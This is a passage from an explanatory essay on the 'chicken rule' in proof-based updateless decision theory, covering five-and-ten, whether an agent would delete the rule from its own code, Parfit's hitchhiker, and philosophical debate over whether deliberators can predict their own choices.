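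Without such faults, the agent may never correct a mistaken belief about itself. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer. It plans only one step ahead and is unsure whether it would choose to swim once in the water, so it never jumps in and never finds out. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in its own future choices acts almost optimally, but later marked it as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

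## Is the rule an unprincipled patch? An agent that could delete it

Wyeth's swimmer stays on the island because it is unsure what it would do once in the water. An agent with the chicken rule has a similar problem if it can edit its own program, because S may be unable to prove what the edited program will do. Benson-Tilsen asked whether a UDT agent would delete the rule from its source code if it could, and left the question open. If the agent would delete the rule, then the rule looks like something the programmer forced on an agent that has no use for it.

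### Keeping or deleting the rule

If S is sound, the rule never fires, but removing it can still change what the agent does. This is because the agent searches for proofs about its own program, and removing the rule changes what S can prove about that program. In five-and-ten with the harmful search order, the agent takes the ten with the rule and the five without it. Removing the rule would be harmless if the agent went on searching for proofs about its old program, but then it would no longer be reasoning about itself. Even someone who knows that S is sound should therefore keep the rule, unless something else does the same job.

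The agent cannot use this argument, because S cannot prove its own soundness. It must rely on what S proves about each version. For example, suppose one program, the editor, either keeps or deletes the rule in a second program, the chooser, which then takes one of the two bills. The editor is Slepnev's three-step agent, both programs use PA, and the chooser has the harmful search order. PA proves, by the nine-line derivation, that the chooser takes the five if the editor deletes the rule, so deleting has a provable utility of 5.

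Keeping the rule really brings 10, but PA cannot prove outright that a chooser with the rule takes the ten. In models where PA is inconsistent, the chooser takes whichever bill it checks first. In models where PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, it takes the bill it checks second. The editor also follows the rule, so its behaviour changes in the same models. The result depends on the order in which each program checks its actions:

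| | Chooser checks 10 first | Chooser checks 5 first |
|---|---|---|
| Editor checks "keep" first | keeps the rule | deletes it or gives up |
| Editor checks "delete" first | deletes it or gives up | keeps the rule |

In the top left case, the editor keeps the rule and the chooser takes the ten in models of PA where PA is inconsistent. In models where PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, the editor deletes the rule, so any statement about what happens if it keeps the rule is trivially true. In all the remaining models, a chooser with the rule takes the ten. The statement that keeping the rule brings 10 is therefore true in every model, so PA proves it and the editor keeps the rule.

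In the top right case, the chooser takes the five where PA is inconsistent, so 5 is the only utility that PA can prove for keeping the rule. Deleting also brings 5. If the editor breaks ties in favour of deleting, it keeps the rule only in models where PA is inconsistent. PA then proves that keeping brings 5, and the editor deletes the rule and gets 5. If ties go to keeping, a proof that keeping brings 5 would make the editor keep the rule and get 10, so a sound PA has no such proof, and the editor gives up. The bottom row works the same way. This is Karl's difficulty from the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a later version of the agent in place of the other player.

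An editor that uses the stronger axioms of PA+2 keeps the rule in all four cases, because PA+2 proves that a chooser using PA takes the ten, whatever the order of its checks. But an editor that has to approve a chooser as strong as itself still faces the original difficulty.

The editor might also have a better option than deleting the rule. Suppose it can replace the explicit rule with a search that starts from the best outcome and considers the ten first. PA proves that this program takes the ten, so replacing the rule has a provable utility of 10. The agent now gets 10 in all four cases, in two of them by replacing the explicit rule. An agent may thus have good reason to replace the explicit rule, but only with a program that follows it implicitly.

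### Sabotaged self-knowledge

Benson-Tilsen also objected that the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". The best reply is Benson-Tilsen's own conclusion that this unappealing strategy may be unavoidable for an agent that knows everything its axioms imply. The paper calls the result about search orders only "some small evidence" for this, because it covers one simple class of agents. It finds further support in the trouble probabilistic agents have with actions of probability 0. Benson-Tilsen suggested avoiding the problem with a theory of logical uncertainty, which would describe how to reason without knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs.

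S can still prove what each action leads to, so "sabotage" overstates what the agent loses. But as the editing example shows, an agent that cannot prove what it will do may also be unable to prove what its successor will do, and so may undervalue a successor that would serve it well.

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* worried that the agent might learn its action by observation, for example by watching a copy of itself act in exactly the same situation. The commenter also raised Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a traveller stranded in the desert only if the driver foresees that the traveller will pay on reaching town. A traveller already in town can infer that they will pay. If an agent with the chicken rule added its arrival in town to S as an axiom, S would prove that it pays, and the rule would make it refuse. A driver who foresaw this would leave the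 agent in the desert.

UDT already has an answer to this. In Wei Dai's original formulation, the agent chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation, without first taking any observation as given. S then proves that a policy of paying leads to rescue and a policy of refusing leads to being left behind, so the agent pays. The chicken rule is therefore safe here only in combination with another part of UDT, the choice of a policy.

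### A rule that does not follow from the agent's goals

Benson-Tilsen understandably described the rule as a patch. An agent that wants money gains nothing by taking an action merely because it has proved that it won't. A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed a more natural rival rule, in which the agent ignores any such action and takes the best of the rest.

The proposal fails in five-and-ten. The program needs a default for when S rules out every action. Suppose S is PA and the default is to take the five.

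1. Suppose PA proves that A takes the five. It then proves that A does not take the ten, so A ignores the ten.
2. If PA does not rule out the five as well, the five is the only action left and A takes it. If PA rules out both, A takes the default, which is also the five.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves A = 5, then A = 5".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 5.

The agent takes the five no matter how much the ten is worth. If the default is the ten, the agent takes the ten by the same argument, even if doing so means paying a fine. If the default is to give up, the agent always gives up.

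Nesov called this fault "fatalist decision-making" in a reply to the commenter. The commenter had imagined that S would compare the utilities and rule out only the worse action. But S would then have to prove that it does not rule out the better one, and a consistent S cannot prove that any statement is unprovable in S. The commenter soon withdrew the idea.

This is the best answer to the charge that the rule serves no goal. The agent's goals can influence its choice only if S leaves the choice open, and the rule ensures that S does. Nesov thought there were probably other ways to do this.

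### A disastrous action on the list

The rule requires the agent to take any action on its list, however disastrous, if S proves that the agent will not take it. The person who rediscovered the rule in 2023 raised this problem by advising readers to choose a list of acceptable options first.

A sound S contains no such proof. False proofs are also dangerous to agents without the rule, which would take a disastrous action if S wrongly proved that it brings a million dollars. But the rule lets another kind of false theorem cause a disaster, and a careful programmer might supply it. Suppose someone verifies in ZFC that the agent A will never burn down its building, and then adds "A will not burn down the building" to S as an axiom. S now proves that A won't do it, so the rule applies and A may start the fire at once. The axiom is false because adding it changed the agent that had been verified.

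Such assurances therefore have to stay in a system that the agent does not use. Leaving disastrous actions off the list is safer still, and loses nothing if they would never have been the best choice. Checking for the first proof that rules out any action protects an agent whose axioms are consistent but unsound, but it does not help here, because under that version of the rule the new axiom makes S inconsistent.

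### Nesov's second thoughts

Nesov began to doubt that the rule solves the problem of counterfactuals after noticing that one could instead replace the agent with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse. With the rule, the agent makes itself incomprehensible to S, so nobody has to find its copies first. Nesov compared this to formalising free will by an act of free will that remains mysterious. But the rule works only for someone who can write the agent's program. It doesn't show what an existing program without the rule, such as one that always returns Low, would have achieved by choosing differently. The rule is therefore a way to build agents that can evaluate their options, but it doesn't explain in general what "would have" means.

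Other readers of Slepnev's post looked for a more principled method. One suggested imagining a tiny probability p that any copy of the agent is really a different program that acts at random. Every action then has a positive probability, without the real agent having to behave randomly. Slepnev answered that this solves Newcomb's problem if the random program replaces the agent and the predictor's copy together, but probably not if it replaces them independently. If the normal agent takes both boxes and the replacements are independent, the agent takes one box only when the random program has replaced it. The predictor's copy is probably still normal in that case, so the predictor has probably predicted two boxes, and one-boxing looks worthless. The method therefore needs someone to specify that both are replaced together, which requires knowing which programs are copies of the agent.

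Another reader proposed that the agent assume "A = a" and then add what it knows in a fixed order, discarding anything that contradicts what it has already accepted. The axioms of S would come first, then the world program apart from A, and A's own source code last, so that the source code is what the agent discards. Slepnev liked the idea of an ordering but thought it would be hard to separate the world program from A, which again means finding everything in the world that depends on the agent. The reader agreed that choosing the order was very difficult. Both alternatives are closer to what people mean by "what would happen if", but they leave unsolved the problem of finding what depends on the agent, which the chicken rule avoids.

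### Can someone who is deliberating predict their own choice?

Philosophers have long disputed whether a person can deliberate about a choice and predict it at the same time. The work below does not discuss the chicken rule, and most of it is about people with degrees of belief, not programs that search for proofs, so only some of the arguments apply to the rule.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguished the weak thesis, that someone who is choosing gives no option a probability of 0 or 1, from the strong thesis, that they give their options no probabilities at all. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended the strong thesis, partly with arguments about bets. Spohn pointed out that a person's willingness to bet on their own action depends on the gain and not on the odds. Suppose a gain of more than 4 would make you prefer an action you would otherwise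 reject. You should then accept a bet on it that costs 10 and pays 15, a gain of 5, but refuse one that costs 4 and pays 6, a gain of 2, although the odds are the same. Rabinowicz replied that this shows only that betting odds do not always measure belief. This exchange does not bear on the proof version of the rule, since S has no betting odds.

Levi's main argument, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), comes much closer. Levi held that an option is available to a deliberator only if it is a "serious possibility", meaning it is consistent with everything they fully believe. Suppose a deliberator is certain of choosing rationally and knows which options are best. Then no other option is a serious possibility, so only the best options are available. Principles of rational choice, which are meant to eliminate inferior options, would have nothing to eliminate.

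Nesov's case against the rival rule is nearly the same. If S proves which action the agent takes, only that action remains and comparing utilities can't affect the choice. The chicken rule also satisfies Levi's version of the weak thesis, since if S is sound, every action is consistent with everything S proves. But Levi stated a requirement on what a deliberator may believe, whereas the chicken rule ensures that a program meets a similar requirement, because the program would take any action that S proved it would not take.

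Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gave several replies to Levi:

- Rational people need not be certain that they will choose rationally. This fits the agent well, because S cannot prove that the agent will get past the chicken rule and compare utilities.
- Someone who is certain of choosing rationally may still need time to work out which option is best, and until then the others remain possible. This helps an agent with a limited search. An agent with an oracle learns at once what S proves, and Hájek remarked that for an ideally rational agent it would be rationality that crowds out deliberation.
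- A person who is certain to choose the red wine is still able to choose the white. This is true of people, but it does not help the agent.

The last reply does not carry over because of how the agent reasons about actions it won't take. A diner who is certain to order red wine does not conclude that ordering white would bring a million dollars, but an agent that has proved it will not take the ten can prove that if it takes the ten, it will get a million dollars. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes a passage in which Frank Ramsey reads "If I do p, q will result" as "Either not-p or q", which is also what the conditional means in S. Ramsey added that the deliberator is not trying to discover whether p is true, but has the power to make it true or false. Someone who reads conditionals as Ramsey did has good reason to accept this second point too, because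 a proof of not-p would establish every conditional that begins "If I do p".

Spohn also argued that probabilities for one's own options play no useful role in choosing. Rabinowicz answered that they might still be harmless, and that Spohn would need to show that they do harm. In five-and-ten, self-prediction does harm an agent that relies on proofs, though not a person who can tell a real consequence from a spurious one. Rabinowicz added that self-prediction could even help, because people can spend less time thinking about unattractive options they are unlikely to choose. This is bad advice for the agent, because ignoring an action when S rules it out is the rival rule, under which the agent takes its default.

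James Joyce proposed a different remedy. In *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), he argued against Levi that agents can, and need to, hold beliefs about their own acts while deliberating. In a later paper that Liu and Price discuss, he held that a free agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do, because its belief about its decision helps make that belief true. The agent can keep such beliefs as long as it doesn't use them to calculate what each action is worth. This would be ideal for a proof-searching agent but is hard to adopt, because once "A ≠ 10" is a theorem, its consequences are theorems too, and nobody has a general way to pick out the conditionals that depend on it.

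Liu and Price thought that much of the dispute was about words. They imagined an agent whose own system of beliefs cannot assign probabilities to its next action, but who carries a digital assistant that can. Whether this agent can predict its choice depends on whether one counts the assistant as part of the agent. In the exact counterpart for proofs, an agent that uses PA carries a device that uses PA+2 and proves which bill the agent will take. The device does no harm unless the agent consults it when deciding.

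*Does Deliberation Limit Prediction?* (Askell 2019) considers a more modest claim, that a free agent's action cannot always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent does not choose at random. The chicken rule supports this claim for one predictor, S. Although A is deterministic and S has the source code of both A and U, S cannot prove what A does if S is sound. A slightly stronger system can, so the limit depends on the predictor as well as the agent.

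The hardest cases for Levi's side are those in which a person confidently predicts their own choice and then makes it for good reasons. Hieronymi calls these the happy cases in *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026). A friend who knows you well tells you that you will decide to adopt a child, and you believe it. You have not yet made the decision, and as you come to see the reasons for it, your trust in the prediction grows. Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from regarding it as "impervious" to one's decisions. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal, the outcome is uncertain but may still be impervious. There is still a point in deciding whether to adopt, even if you are certain you will, because the adoption depends on your decision.

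When modal UDT considers the ten first, PA proves that the agent will take the ten, and the agent takes it because PA also proves that the ten brings the best outcome. So self-prediction alone doesn't cause the failure in five-and-ten, and the explicit chicken rule forbids more of it than necessary. But prediction and decision also agree in the nine-line derivation, where PA proves that the agent takes the five, and the agent takes it because, according to PA, the ten brings nothing. Hieronymi's deliberator has evidence about what they will do and separate reasons for doing it, so agreement between the two is reassuring. The agent without the chicken rule gets its prediction and its reasons from the same list of theorems, and its reason for rejecting the ten follows from the prediction that it will reject it.
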